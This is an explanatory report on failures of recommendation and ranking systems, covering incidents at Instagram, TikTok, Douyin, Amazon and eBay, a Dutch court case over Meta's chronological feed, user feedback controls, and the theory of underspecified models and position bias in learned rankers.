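On 26 February 2025, Instagram users in many countries found violent videos filling Reels, the app's short-video feed. *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* (Duffy, 2025) described a stream of clips of people being beaten or killed, many with Instagram's own "sensitive content" label. The next day Meta apologised and said it had fixed "an error that caused some users to see content" that it should not have recommended. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* noted that the company gave no details of the problem. Meta did not say how many users were affected or when the error began.

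In January, Meta had announced that it would end its fact-checking programme and limit automated removal to the most serious violations. A spokesperson told Duffy that the error had nothing to do with those changes, but outsiders have no way to check that claim.

The labels narrow the possible causes a little. Instagram must have identified a video as sensitive before labeling it, so detection worked for the labeled videos. The failure came later, when the flag should have kept them out of people's recommendations. That would make it similar to the Facebook fault.

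Matthew Furman, a student in Arizona who runs more than 40 pages of graphic videos, told CBS News that posts several months old suddenly went viral on the day of the incident and that he gained about 200,000 followers. He concluded that Instagram had changed its algorithm, because such videos "always have the highest retention and engagement". But he could not see whether the ranker had changed. The same result would have followed if the ranker had always scored these videos highly and a filter that had been holding them back stopped working.

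Since 2022, Instagram users who want to avoid this material have been able to choose "less" sensitive content instead of "standard" or "more", and since September 2024 accounts for teenagers have started on "less". The setting affects only posts that Instagram's automated system has flagged. If the software was not acting on flags on 26 February, choosing "less" would not have protected anyone, and Meta did not say whether the setting had worked. There is weak evidence that another safeguard, Meta's policy of showing flagged posts only to adults, failed. A school counsellor in Utah told CBS News that some fourth graders were joking that day about what they were seeing. The children may have been using accounts with false birth dates or looking at somebody else's phone.

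Between February and April 2025, CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted real violence packaged as short meme videos. Instagram's "suggested for you" feature had recommended more than 300 accounts that already had flagged posts. Meta told the reporters that its policy was not to recommend violent content. Under its published rule, which is looser, sensitive posts "may not be eligible for recommendations". That rule also concerns posts, while the feature suggested accounts, so a system could follow the rule by withholding a flagged video and still recommend the account that published it.

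The reporters also found gaps in the flagging. In about 40 heavily flagged accounts, they often found nearly identical clips with and without a warning. On 25 April, one account posted a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, which Instagram labelled as sensitive, and another of a highway crash throwing someone out of a car, which it did not label. Without that label, Instagram could show the second video to a user on the strictest setting even when every component was working.

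Users told CBS News that Instagram had shown them unwanted violence both before and after 26 February. Meta therefore probably fixed a sudden rise above the usual level, but it did not say what that level was. The CBS investigation does not show that level either, because the reporters searched for violent accounts and interviewed people who had complained. The closest figure comes from an internal Meta survey from 2020, cited in a lawsuit against the company, in which about 12% of Instagram users reported seeing graphic content.

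### Creed and Soulja Boy, 2026

Instagram suggests songs to go with the photos and videos people post. According to a CNN report carried by KSL, a Utah news outlet, the suggestions are supposed to be based on factors such as the songs the person has used before and what the picture shows. By August 2026, users were complaining that Instagram suggested "Higher", a 1999 hit by the American rock band Creed, for practically everything. One user reported nearly giving in and adding it to a picture of a Caesar salad. Another was "pretty sure" that Creed was paying Meta, though nobody has produced evidence of this.

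An Instagram spokesperson first replied that the app always recommended the Creed song to her too. The company then looked into it and found that the song "is being recommended to more people than intended". She said engineers were working on a fix and still investigating. 444's *Az Instagram még egy cézársalátás poszthoz is a Creed egyik számát ajánlotta* (2026) dates the statement to Thursday 8 October.

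Users had made the same complaint about "Turn My Swag On" by the rapper Soulja Boy. The spokesperson said that case was "not a bug", because the song "is actually popular on IG".

Users saw the same pattern with both songs, which were old hits that appeared implausibly often beside unrelated pictures. Popularity could plausibly have explained the Creed suggestions too. Loudwire's *Instagram Rep Confesses to Too Many Creed Recommendations* pointed out that "Higher" is the band's second most streamed song on Spotify and that a video of Creed performing it at a Thanksgiving football game had gone viral. Someone with only this evidence might reasonably have concluded that both songs were learned preferences, or that both were faults.

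Instagram has better evidence. If it suggested each song on a million posts, and users typically accepted 2% of suggestions, they might add the Soulja Boy song to 30,000 posts and the Creed song to 2,000. Instagram could then tell that the Soulja Boy song was worth suggesting and the Creed song was not. But users would have rejected the first song on 970,000 posts and the second on 998,000, and to nearly all of those users the suggestion would look like a mistake.

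Even Instagram's own figures on a song's popularity could mislead the company, because a song that Instagram suggests widely will end up on more posts and so become more popular there. The number of people who searched for the song by name would be better evidence that they wanted it. Instagram released no figures of either kind.

"More people than intended" is an odd phrase for a system that matches songs to people and pictures, because such a system need not have an intended audience for any particular song. Instagram may limit how widely it suggests one track, and that limit may have failed, or an experiment may have reached too many accounts. It is also possible that the model had learned to favour "Higher" from real behaviour, and that Instagram decided it didn't like the result once the complaints became a news story. In that case, the difference between the two songs would be that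 the company was prepared to defend one suggestion and not the other.

### Douyin and TikTok, 2026

Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, seemed to stop personalizing some users' feeds on the evening of 31 August 2026. People who normally watched anime or pet videos got health tips, AI-generated dramas and military clips, according to City News Service's *Douyin Users Complain After Algorithm Appears to 'Forget' Their Tastes*. Restarting the app did not help, and some users found that marking videos "not interested" had no effect. Other accounts worked normally.

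By the next day, Douyin's recommendation failure was the top topic on the social network Weibo, with 550 million views. 李 reported in *抖音推荐算法突然大面积错乱* (2026) that a customer-service agent blamed "system optimisation" when a reporter contacted the company as a user. The agent could not say when the problem would end, and Douyin did not answer the newspaper's questions. The agent's phrase might mean that an update went wrong, but it is weak evidence because the agent was probably not an engineer.

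Press reports said that users' interest tags had failed, which does not fit Douyin's own description of its system very well. In April 2025 one of its algorithm engineers said the app hardly relied on tags any more and instead used neural networks to predict what each user would do, as 蔡 reported in *抖音揭露演算法機制* (2025). He also said that the app deliberately shows people some unfamiliar material and removes content they mark "not interested". The design therefore explains some unfamiliar material in the feed, but not a "not interested" button that does nothing. The ranker may have lost access to some users' viewing histories, a case of missing data like that of X's mutuals, which would also explain why other accounts were normal. Douyin has not confirmed this or any other cause.

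TikTok had two disturbances in January 2026. In the first, early in the month, users in Europe and the United States complained that the For You feed kept showing videos they had already watched or liked, some of them months old. The Tab's *Yes, it's a glitch* relayed a popular theory that Oracle was retraining the algorithm on American data, as planned under a deal to restructure TikTok's US business. The theory is unproven, and Anews' *TikTok hit by surge of old videos amid algorithm woes* (2026) noted that it does not explain why Europeans had the same problem. TikTok said that routine testing might be involved and that its system sometimes brings back liked videos in case people want to see them again, which would make at least some of the repetition deliberate.

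The second disturbance began early on 25 January, three days after the restructuring, when a winter storm cut power to an Oracle data centre. Down Detector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received more than 585,000 reports in 24 hours, according to TheWrap's *TikTok's Early Outage Heightens Censorship and Monetization Concerns*. Some users could not post, while others saw generic videos or the same few over and over.

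TikTok blamed a "cascading systems failure", but Engadget's *A TikTok US power outage caused a 'cascading systems failure'* (2026) noted that its statement did not directly address the recommendations. VICE's *TikTok's New U.S.-Owned Operation Is Already Having Problems* (2026) attributed the old videos users were seeing to a storm, which is plausible if the outage cut the ranker off from users' histories. PetaPixel's *After a Disastrous First Week, TikTok US Says its Service is Restored* (2026) reported that when TikTok announced the restoration, it listed finding new content among the affected features and said the failure had hit tens of thousands of servers. TikTok still did not describe how the outage had changed what people saw.

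Many users suspected censorship because TikTok's new investors included allies of President Trump. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the problems to the suppression of content critical of Trump, and Oracle responded by confirming the power failure, according to Reuters' *Oracle says data center outage causing issues faced by US TikTok users* (2026). In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues tested the claim on more than 100,000 videos, comparing political topics, including immigration raids and two fatal shootings, with recipes and the Oscars. Posts on every topic fell to almost zero on 25 January. An outage would explain this better than political censorship, since censors would have had little reason to suppress recipes.

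The study is good evidence against large-scale suppression of those topics. It cannot rule out the removal of a few posts, and its totals do not show what any one person's feed contained. It therefore cannot settle, for example, the complaint of a user quoted in The Root's *Black TikTokers Are Not Happy With The App's New Management*, who said pro-Trump videos had replaced the ones she was about to watch. TikTok said it had not changed its algorithm since the takeover. Guinaudeau responded in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) that the company could say "just about anything" on the subject and outsiders could not verify it.

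### What the companies disclosed

None of the companies appears to have published a fuller explanation of these incidents since. In an earlier, similar case in January 2019, a YouTube representative agreed on Reddit that "something weird is up" with the site's recommendations and later added that the company had found and fixed the cause. Hale (2019) reported that YouTube gave no further information.

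The Facebook fault is the only one below that employees are known to have noticed first, and it lasted much longer than the others. Users notice a video of a killing between two cooking videos, or Creed beside a salad, but they have no reason to suspect that a misleading post near the top of the feed should have been thirty places lower.

| Incident | Who noticed first, on the public record | Time to fix | Scale disclosed | Cause disclosed |
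|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook demotions | Engineers, October 2021 | About five months; the bug dated from 2019 | Up to 30% more views for repeat misinformation offenders; up to half of News Feed views exposed to risk (leaked) | "A software bug" |
| Instagram Reels | Users, 26 February 2025 | About a day after the complaints | "Some users" | None |
| Creed on Instagram | Users, by August 2026 | Not fixed by 8 October | "More people than intended" | None |
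| Douyin | Users, 31 August 2026 | Not disclosed | None | "System optimisation", from customer service only |
| TikTok's repeated videos | Users, early January 2026 | Not disclosed | None | Possibly routine testing |
| TikTok's outage | Users, 25 January 2026 | About a week | Tens of thousands of servers | Power failure; the effect on recommendations not explained |

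## Tests of sort options and feedback buttons

The label "Price: low to high" clearly specifies how a list should be ordered, so anyone with a browser can check whether the list matches it. Vaguer labels are harder to check. Outsiders have tested price sorts, chronological feeds, and the buttons people press to see less of something.

### Lowest price first

According to Amazon's *Searching and Browsing for Items*, a help page for shoppers, the low-to-high option lists items from the lowest price to the highest. The page presents the sort options as ways to list results in a specific order and does not warn that choosing one may remove results.

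Shoppers and sellers have repeatedly found that it does. MediaPost's *Is Amazon Suppressing Search Results, Or Is There A Glitch?* gave counts for a search on "igloo cooler". In *Price low to high not working?*, on Amazon's forum for British sellers, Seller_mbpGmLNpgJeL6 passed on a Reddit user's figures and reported seeing much the same. Another seller added a search for books on the Florentine friar Savonarola. Morton ran her own search in 2023 and collected complaints from users in *eBay Magically Disappears Search Results When Using Lowest Price Sort Option*.

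| Search | Results in another order | Results with lowest price first |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, "igloo cooler", on a phone | 1,124 | 118 |
| Amazon, "Star wars" | 100,000 | 42 |
| Amazon, "Savonarola", in books | 868 | 9 |
| eBay, "stratocaster" | over 57,000 | 60 |
| eBay, "Morgan Dollar", uncertified coins | 80,000 | 2 |
| eBay, a motorcycle part | 257 | 47 |

The larger numbers are probably estimates, and most of the counts come from unverified forum posts. Still, a shopper can count nine books by hand, and nine is far fewer than 868.

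One possible cause is that a shop's search, like a feed, begins with candidate retrieval. If the software retrieves only the best matches and then sorts those by price, the cheapest item may be missing from the results.

Another is a relevance filter. Someone who sorts a camera search by lowest price does not want to scroll through pages of lens cloths to reach the first camera, so a shop has good reason to drop weak matches when it sorts this way. In the example below, the figures are invented and the match score runs from 0 to 1.

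| Item | Price | Match | Position in a full sort | Position if the shop sorts only the three best matches | Position if it drops matches below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens cloth | $3 | 0.20 | 1 | – | – |
| Strap | $9 | 0.40 | 2 | – | – |
| Used camera | $60 | 0.70 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Basic camera | $80 | 0.95 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Better camera | $150 | 0.85 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Best camera | $200 | 0.90 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

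The filter helps the shopper, but the cut-off hides the cheapest camera. A tester has to know what is missing to find this fault, because all three lists are correctly sorted from lowest to highest price and would pass a test that only compared each price with the one above it.

The counts help somewhat to tell the two causes apart. A simple cut-off should leave the same number of items in either sort order. The Savonarola search returned 9 books with the cheapest first and 720 with the most expensive first, and the search for Morgan dollars (old American silver coins) returned 2 and 80,000. Something was evidently removing items only when the cheapest came first, as a filter against cheap accessories would. But such a filter doesn't explain why the cooler search also shrank, from 707 results to 186, when someone on a desktop computer put the highest price first. On eBay, several users got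 exactly 160 results for unrelated searches, which looks like a cut-off. But a limit of 160 would not have reduced 257 motorcycle parts to 47, so eBay may have been using both a cut-off and a filter.

If there was a filter, it removed good matches as well as junk. It is hard to believe that only 2 of 80,000 listings in a coin category were good matches for a common coin. The buyer of the motorcycle part also found many items in the full list that were cheaper than the cheapest item in the sorted list.

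eBay users discovered a workaround that says a good deal about the cause. Adding a parameter with the name "recall_filtering" to the end of the page's web address brought the stratocaster search back from 60 results to more than 51,000, still with the lowest price first. (Recall is search engineers' word for the share of relevant items that a search finds.) This makes it unlikely that eBay's software simply could not sort so many items. Someone had built a step that removed results, along with a way to change it. Whether that person meant it to remove 99.9% of the guitars is another matter.

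A correctly sorted list can also look out of order if the page shows a different price from the one used for sorting, such as one with shipping or tax added. On eBay, a single listing can cover several versions of a product, and one cheap version can put the whole listing at the top. These problems can affect the order of a list, but they don't explain why it shrinks.

Neither company has publicly confirmed why its lists shrank. One seller told MediaPost that Amazon's support staff had first described a fault and later a policy. In a chat, an agent said Amazon had known about the problem for two days and expected to fix it that weekend. Another agent later said by telephone that Amazon shows only the best results by "sales contribution and rank" when someone sorts by price or anything else. Amazon did not respond to the reporter. Morton quotes users' theories about eBay but no explanation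 from the company.

If the telephone agent was right, the policy would affect rare items most. A book that sells twice a year contributes little to sales, so it would be left out of results sorted by price even when it was the cheapest copy of exactly what the shopper wanted. Collectors were prominent among those who complained about eBay.

Some of the sellers' other complaints do not show a fault in the sorting. The seller who searched for Savonarola objected that the customer-review option did not put the books in order of average rating, but Amazon tells shoppers that this option also takes the number of reviews into account. Miller had recommended broadly the same approach when he criticized Amazon's old method. The same seller found that the high-to-low option did not put the books in price order, and nothing in that option's label explains why.

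### Amazon's missing shipping costs

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, tested Amazon's prices more systematically in the summer of 2016. Its *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Shopping Algorithm* describes a program its reporters wrote to simulate a Brooklyn shopper without Prime, Amazon's paid membership, and collect the listings for 250 bestselling products over several weeks. ProPublica's *Amazon Pricing Data* gives the total as 6,973 listings.

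Several sellers often offer the same product on Amazon. The site preselects one offer, in what sellers call the buy box, and lists all the offers on a separate page. At the time, Amazon said it sorted that page by "Price + Shipping", from lowest to highest. The reporters found that the ranking included shipping for most sellers but not for Amazon or for sellers who pay Amazon to handle their deliveries through its Fulfilled by Amazon programme.

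In the best-known example from ProPublica's *Amazon Says It Puts Customers First. But Its Pricing Algorithm Doesn’t*, Amazon preselected its own superglue at $7.80, and one more click revealed shipping of $6.51, for a total of $14.31. Two rival offers cost $6.75 and $7.27, both with free shipping (Fortune, 2016).

That example is about the buy box rather than the price sort. Amazon's glue was the most expensive of the three even without shipping, so a price sort would have put it last whether or not shipping was counted. To see the fault in the sort, suppose another shop had offered the glue for $9 with free shipping. The list would have put Amazon's $7.80 offer above it, although a shopper who had to pay for delivery would have saved $5.31 by choosing the $9 offer.

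The reporters also calculated how much more the preselected offers cost than the cheapest ones. According to figures quoted in TechSpot's *Report claims Amazon search algorithms favor own products*, the average gap was $7.88, and a shopper who bought all 250 recommended items would have spent about $1,400, or 20%, more than necessary. Multiplying $7.88 by 250 gives $1,970, so the average presumably covers only the products that had a cheaper offer. These figures combine the effects of the buy box and the missing shipping costs, so they don't isolate the effect of the sort.

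According to GeekWire, Amazon disputed the report, saying that it relied on assumptions. Delivery was free for Prime members and for orders above $49, and Amazon said that nine out of ten items ordered "can ship for free" and that it had designed the sorting for those items. In *Amazon Defends Its Pricing Algorithm But Distorts Shipping Details*, Umansky replied for ProPublica that the remaining tenth probably amounted to billions of dollars in sales. He also pointed to the "Price + Shipping" description. A spokesman answered that there was "no disparity", because if shipping could be free, Amazon listed the offer that way.

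ProPublica had already accepted that the ranking was correct for people who qualified for free delivery. The word "can" weakens Amazon's defence, because a tube of glue can ship for free if the buyer adds $42 of other goods, but a shopper who wants only the glue pays $6.51. Amazon's figure may not show how many people paid nothing for shipping. The site did display the shipping charge, but one click later.

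This is the only price-sort complaint whose cause the company confirmed. Amazon's software worked as its designers intended, and the dispute was over whether the label described that accurately. The data are ten years old and come from one summer, one address and a list of bestsellers, so they don't show how Amazon's ranking works now.

### A chronological feed that would not stay on

Facebook and Instagram both have a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts. In 2025, users who selected this feed were returned to the usual personalised one when they closed the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other organisations complained about this to the Irish regulator in April (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom went to the Amsterdam District Court, which ruled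 largely in its favour on 2 October.

The case concerned the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to give each of their recommendation systems at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Under Article 27(3), people must be able to choose and change their preferred option directly and easily on the screen that shows the ranked items. Article 25 bans dark patterns, which are designs that mislead people or wear them down.

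CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* sets out how the judge went through the apps screen by screen:

| Screen | Was the non-profiled option easy to reach? |
|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Yes, through a direct switch |
| Instagram home, Android | No, the app hid the switch |
| Instagram Reels | No, the switch was hidden or needed a swipe |
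| Facebook home | No, users had to go through a menu on another screen |
| Facebook comments | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | No, the option did not exist |

The judge also found that the automatic return to the personalised feed was a dark pattern. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that choosing a non-profiled feed takes a deliberate act, so moving to another section of the app could not count as a decision to undo it. Having to choose again at every visit led to "choice fatigue".

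Meta had two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find for Dutch users, or it would have to pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The judge refused some of the group's other requests, including one for a "Profiled" label on the ordinary feed.

Bits of Freedom had used a fast-track procedure because Dutch voters were due to elect a new parliament on 29 October. Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and also that it would need six to twelve months to comply. Fabbri points out that accepting both arguments would have left nothing to enforce. Meta appealed, and on the eve of the election the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until 31 December, so the election took place under the old design. The judges accepted that the changes affected the core of both apps and needed testing, as well as approval from Apple and Google.

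Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who would have to wait until mid-March while it dealt with bugs. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, partly because Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days. By the time of the ruling, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it still disagreed and would contest the point in full proceedings. A spokesperson said the company was "confident" it complied (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*).

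The court rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that a small downward arrow beside "For You" was too obscure a sign that another feed existed, because it thought most people would recognise a drop-down menu. It also declined to consider the group's complaint that the non-profiled version lacked some of the app's functions, because the group had not attached a claim to it.

Checking whether the setting stayed on, as Meta had been ordered to ensure, took months. In Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published in August, Rejo Zenger describes repeated tests with help from users and technical experts. Meta was introducing the changes in phases and showing different groups different versions of the same screen to see which worked best. A tester who found the old design could not tell whether it was a bug, an experiment, or a sign that Meta had applied the order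 to only some users. The group concluded that Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders. This is fairly good evidence because Bits of Freedom, as the claimant, had every reason to report a breach, although the two sides were still discussing whether Meta had met the deadlines.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not reexamine the facts. The order covers only the Netherlands. The Dutch government told parliament that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the act, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the official publications site.

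The case is unusual among ranking failures in that nobody had to prove what Meta intended. The feed reset itself, which the law did not allow, so the judge could decide the matter without asking whether an engineer had made a mistake. The court examined how people reach the chronological feed and whether it stays selected, but not whether it contains every post it should. Outsiders would find that much harder to test, because they would need a complete record of what the followed accounts had posted. Musk's complaint about undelivered posts in Twitter's Following feed shows why this matters, since a feed can be in perfect chronological order with most of its posts missing.

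### Buttons that ask for less

It is hard to say how much a "Not interested" button is supposed to change. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, an explanation for users, states that hiding a reel helps the system show fewer similar reels, but not how many fewer, how similar, or for how long. TikTok is more explicit about the limits. According to Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, it tells users that its topic controls do not eliminate a subject entirely. Seeing a topic again after turning it down therefore does not contradict what TikTok tells users.

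Before-and-after comparisons of feedback buttons are misleading. Suppose football makes up 10% of a person's recommendations during a tournament. The person presses "Not interested", and a month later the share is 4%, a reduction of 60%. If the share also fell from 10% to 5% for similar people who pressed nothing, most of the drop came from the end of the tournament, and the button removed only a fifth of the football that would otherwise have appeared. To measure the button's effect, a researcher has to assign people at random to press it or not, and then decide which later videos count as the kind the button was meant to reduce.

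In 2022, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons by assigning volunteers at random to different ones. Even the most effective button prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. YouTube objected that its controls were not meant to filter out whole topics. The result may not describe YouTube today, because the company may have changed both the buttons and the ranker behind them in the four years since.

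Feedback buttons are hard to judge without knowing what they are supposed to do. If a user rejects one cooking video and another appears, the button has failed if it was supposed to block cooking videos, but it may have worked as intended if it was supposed to block only that channel or style. A researcher who measures "unwanted" recommendations has to decide which was intended. YouTube could have settled this by saying what each button should do and how much it should change recommendations.

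Newer controls let people name the subject, which removes some of the guesswork. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of topics its software has inferred from their activity and lets them edit it. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* reports that Instagram tested the feature in Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed.

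A reporter testing the feature for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* added snowboarding to the list and was surprised by how quickly Reels responded. The first clip to appear was tagged "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing. One clip proves little, but in this case the ranker acted on the request and the classifier that labels videos made the error. Instagram's sensitive-content setting also depends on accurate labels. The reporter also asked for fewer advertisements and got an error message.

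### Asking in plain words

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that accept requests in users' own words. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes a page where users can add and manage topics for the main feed and Reels. They can open it from the three-dot menu on any post. Users who press "Interested" or "Not interested" may also get a follow-up question and can type an answer. A large language model interprets the text, and Meta says recommendations change within the same session.

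This should allow finer distinctions than a button can. Kumari (2026), in *Tired of AI slop?*, gives the example of someone who wants more smartphone reviews but fewer promotional videos. A person who hid a promotional video with the old button might also have seen fewer reviews, because both are about phones and the software had only the hidden video to go by.

The request does not override the ranker, however. Meta says the new system combines the user's text with everything it already knows about what that person enjoys, but it has not said how much weight the text gets. That weight can change which post comes first. Suppose the ranker scores a disaster video at 0.50 and a story from the local newspaper at 0.30 (both figures are invented), and the user asks for fewer disaster videos. If the request lowers the video's score by 0.15, the video still comes first, at 0.35. If it lowers the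 score by 0.25, the newspaper story comes first. In both cases, Meta could truthfully say that it had taken the request into account.

Meta also did not specify in its Facebook announcement how long a user's request stays in effect. Threads, Meta's text-based app, already had a feature called "Dear Algo", in which people address a request to the algorithm in a public post, and others can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Those requests expire after three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That limit suits Meta's own examples, such as wanting more basketball posts during a live game or avoiding talk of a television series one has not yet watched, but it would not suit a person who wants to stop seeing videos about an illness.

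Trattner, who studies news recommendation, considers cases where users' behavior conflicts with their instructions, such as when someone asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one to the end. He argues that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" could keep adapting. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already recommend that user feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

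We do not yet know how well the Facebook controls work. Meta gave no measurements when it announced them, and its claim that recommendations respond in real time concerns only speed. A feed can respond at once and revert within days, so a trial of a few minutes, like the one with the snowboarding clip, would miss the most important failure. Trattner proposes longer tests of whether an excluded topic returns too early, whether "show less" reduces a topic relative to a suitable baseline, and whether people understand what has replaced it. An outsider could check a request for "no videos about cancer until March" by counting the cancer videos shown before then. Checking a request for "fewer disaster videos" requires a comparison group, which Meta is best placed to provide because it can withhold the effect of the request from randomly chosen users and see what they would have been shown.

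## Theory: why a learned ranking can depart from its design

The ranking failures that companies have explained were mostly faults in the software around a ranker. But a ranker can also produce an order nobody wanted while every component runs as designed. Researchers have worked out several ways this can happen, the simplest of which can be explained with arithmetic alone. The theory shows which assumptions each one depends on, but not how often it happens in real apps.

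### Equally accurate models that disagree

Engineers usually check a new ranker by setting aside a random part of their records, training on the rest, and measuring how well the model predicts the part they set aside. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this check leaves a great deal undecided. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on such a test. The test measures a model's risk,

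R(f) = E[ loss( f(x), y ) ]

which is the average penalty for the difference between the model's prediction f(x) and the real outcome y, over cases like those in the training data. When many models come close to the lowest possible risk, something has to decide between them, and it may be as arbitrary as the random numbers with which training began. If the company has a requirement that the test does not measure, only luck determines whether the model meets it.

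Suppose a travel site's records contain only hotels that charge $50 per star (all the figures in this example are invented). Six percent of the people who see a two-star hotel at $100 book it, and 12 percent of those who see a four-star hotel at $200 do. Two rankers learn from these records.

| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the predicted booking rate, in % | 4 × stars − price/50 | 2 × stars + price/50 |
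| Two stars, $100 | 6 | 6 |
| Four stars, $200 | 12 | 12 |
| Four stars, price cut to $150 | 13 | 11 |

Both rankers predict perfectly on the training records and on any records the engineers set aside, because those hotels charge $50 per star too. If a four-star hotel then cuts its price to $150, ranker A moves it above the other four-star hotels, but ranker B moves it below them. Any formula a × stars + b × price fits the records as long as a + 50b = 3. The engineers could narrow the choice by adding records of a few discounted hotels, but not by adding a million more records of hotels that charge $50 per star.

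In real data, two inputs that nearly always move together are enough to cause the problem. D'Amour and colleagues showed this with genetic data, in which many variants are near-duplicates. They built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure, each using different variants to represent the same groups. The models performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied widely on everyone else. How well a model did on British participants barely predicted how well it did on others (correlation 0.135).

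None of their case studies was a ranker, but engineers have reported the same thing in ranking systems. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), an account of the model that predicts clicks on Google's ads, reports that two copies of a deep model can have the same average accuracy but differ by as much as 20% in their predictions for individual ads. One copy might give an ad a 4.5% chance of a click and the other 5.5%, which is enough to change the ad's position. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) describes the effect on a user who searches again for the second job on an earlier list and gets a different list.

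If many models pass the test, engineers can add another criterion to choose among them. D'Amour and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy little, if at all, because the models were equally accurate to begin with. On the travel site, a rule that a lower price must never reduce the predicted booking rate would exclude ranker B.

The rule would settle little else. A ranker that predicts 3 × stars and ignores price satisfies it, and so does one that overreacts to every discount. The rule may also be wrong, since some travellers take a low price as a warning, and a price constraint that Airbnb's engineers tried in live search lost bookings. Designers also have to think of such a rule before they can impose it.

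Another approach is to reduce the disagreement between models. Google's engineers found that averaging three copies of a model cut the typical difference in predictions from 17% to 12%. They then brought it below 10% for a single model, with slightly better accuracy, by using a smoother mathematical function inside the network. But models can agree and still be wrong, as when averaging rankers A and B gives 3 × stars, which does not respond to a price cut. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses a separate set of records to find and correct local errors in the models that disagree. This works only if those records contain the relevant cases, and the travel site has no records of discounts because nobody has ever offered one. For medical models, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) recommends combining several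 models and giving no answer when they conflict. A doctor can take over such a case, but a feed must still rank some item first.

### Clicks depend on what people see

Rankers learn from clicks, and people can click only on what they have seen. The tendency of higher items to get more clicks because more people see them is called position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model of it:

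P(click) = P(seen) × P(relevant)

Here "relevant" means the user would click on the item after seeing it. Suppose two equally relevant items are each displayed 1,000 times, one near the top of the page and one lower down.

| | Higher item | Lower item |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a user sees it | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of a click once seen | 20% | 20% |
| Clicks | 120 | 60 |
| Clicks divided by the true chance of being seen | 200 | 200 |
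| The same, if engineers put the lower item's chance at 40% | 200 | 150 |
| The same, if they put it at 15% | 200 | 400 |

A ranker trained on the raw clicks would score the higher item as twice as good. More data would only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong estimate. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a ranker that ignored position bias hardly improved with more clicks.

Dividing each item's clicks by its chance of being seen gives 200 for both items, the number of clicks each would have received if everyone had seen it. This method, called inverse propensity weighting, recovers the true values on average if every relevant item has some chance of being seen.

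The last two rows of the table show what happens when engineers get that chance wrong. If they overestimate it, they correct too little, but 150 is still closer to the truth than 60. If they underestimate it, the lower item looks twice as good as its equal, and the ranker will promote it for no reason. In the simulations too, overestimating small chances was tolerable, but underestimating them could do harm. Small chances also magnify the effect of accidental clicks. If only 1% of users see an item, the correction counts one mistaken click as 100. Engineers therefore often set a minimum for the estimate, which deliberately leaves some of the bias in place. With little data, ignoring the bias could work better than correcting for it without such a minimum.

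A search engine can estimate how likely users are to see each position by swapping results. If the same result gets 12 clicks per hundred displays in first place and 6 in fourth place, users presumably see fourth place half as often. Joachims and colleagues tested this for a week on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one drawn at random from the first 21 places. A ranker trained with a correction based on these estimates performed better than the hand-tuned one the site had been using.

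Without such swaps, the click records may not be enough to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. If a result always appears first and gets clicks on 12% of displays, it could be that 60% of users see it and 20% of those find it relevant, or that 40% see it and 30% of those find it relevant. Both explanations fit every click, so this is another case of underspecification, like the one with price and stars.

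Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when a common type of industrial ranker can separate the effects of relevance and position. The ranker adds the outputs of two networks, one for relevance and one for position, to predict a click. Adding any amount to the position score and subtracting it from the relevance score leaves the prediction unchanged. The scores can be determined only if the same items, or at least items with similar features, appear in different positions, and these overlaps link all the positions.

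A ranker that reliably puts the best results first rarely shows them anywhere else, so its successor can learn less from its records. Hager and colleagues found that the existing ranker does no harm if the model of user behaviour is exactly right and the overlaps exist. When the model is wrong, the existing ranker can amplify the errors. They propose reweighting the records to compensate, which reduces the problem but does not supply data for positions where a result was never shown.

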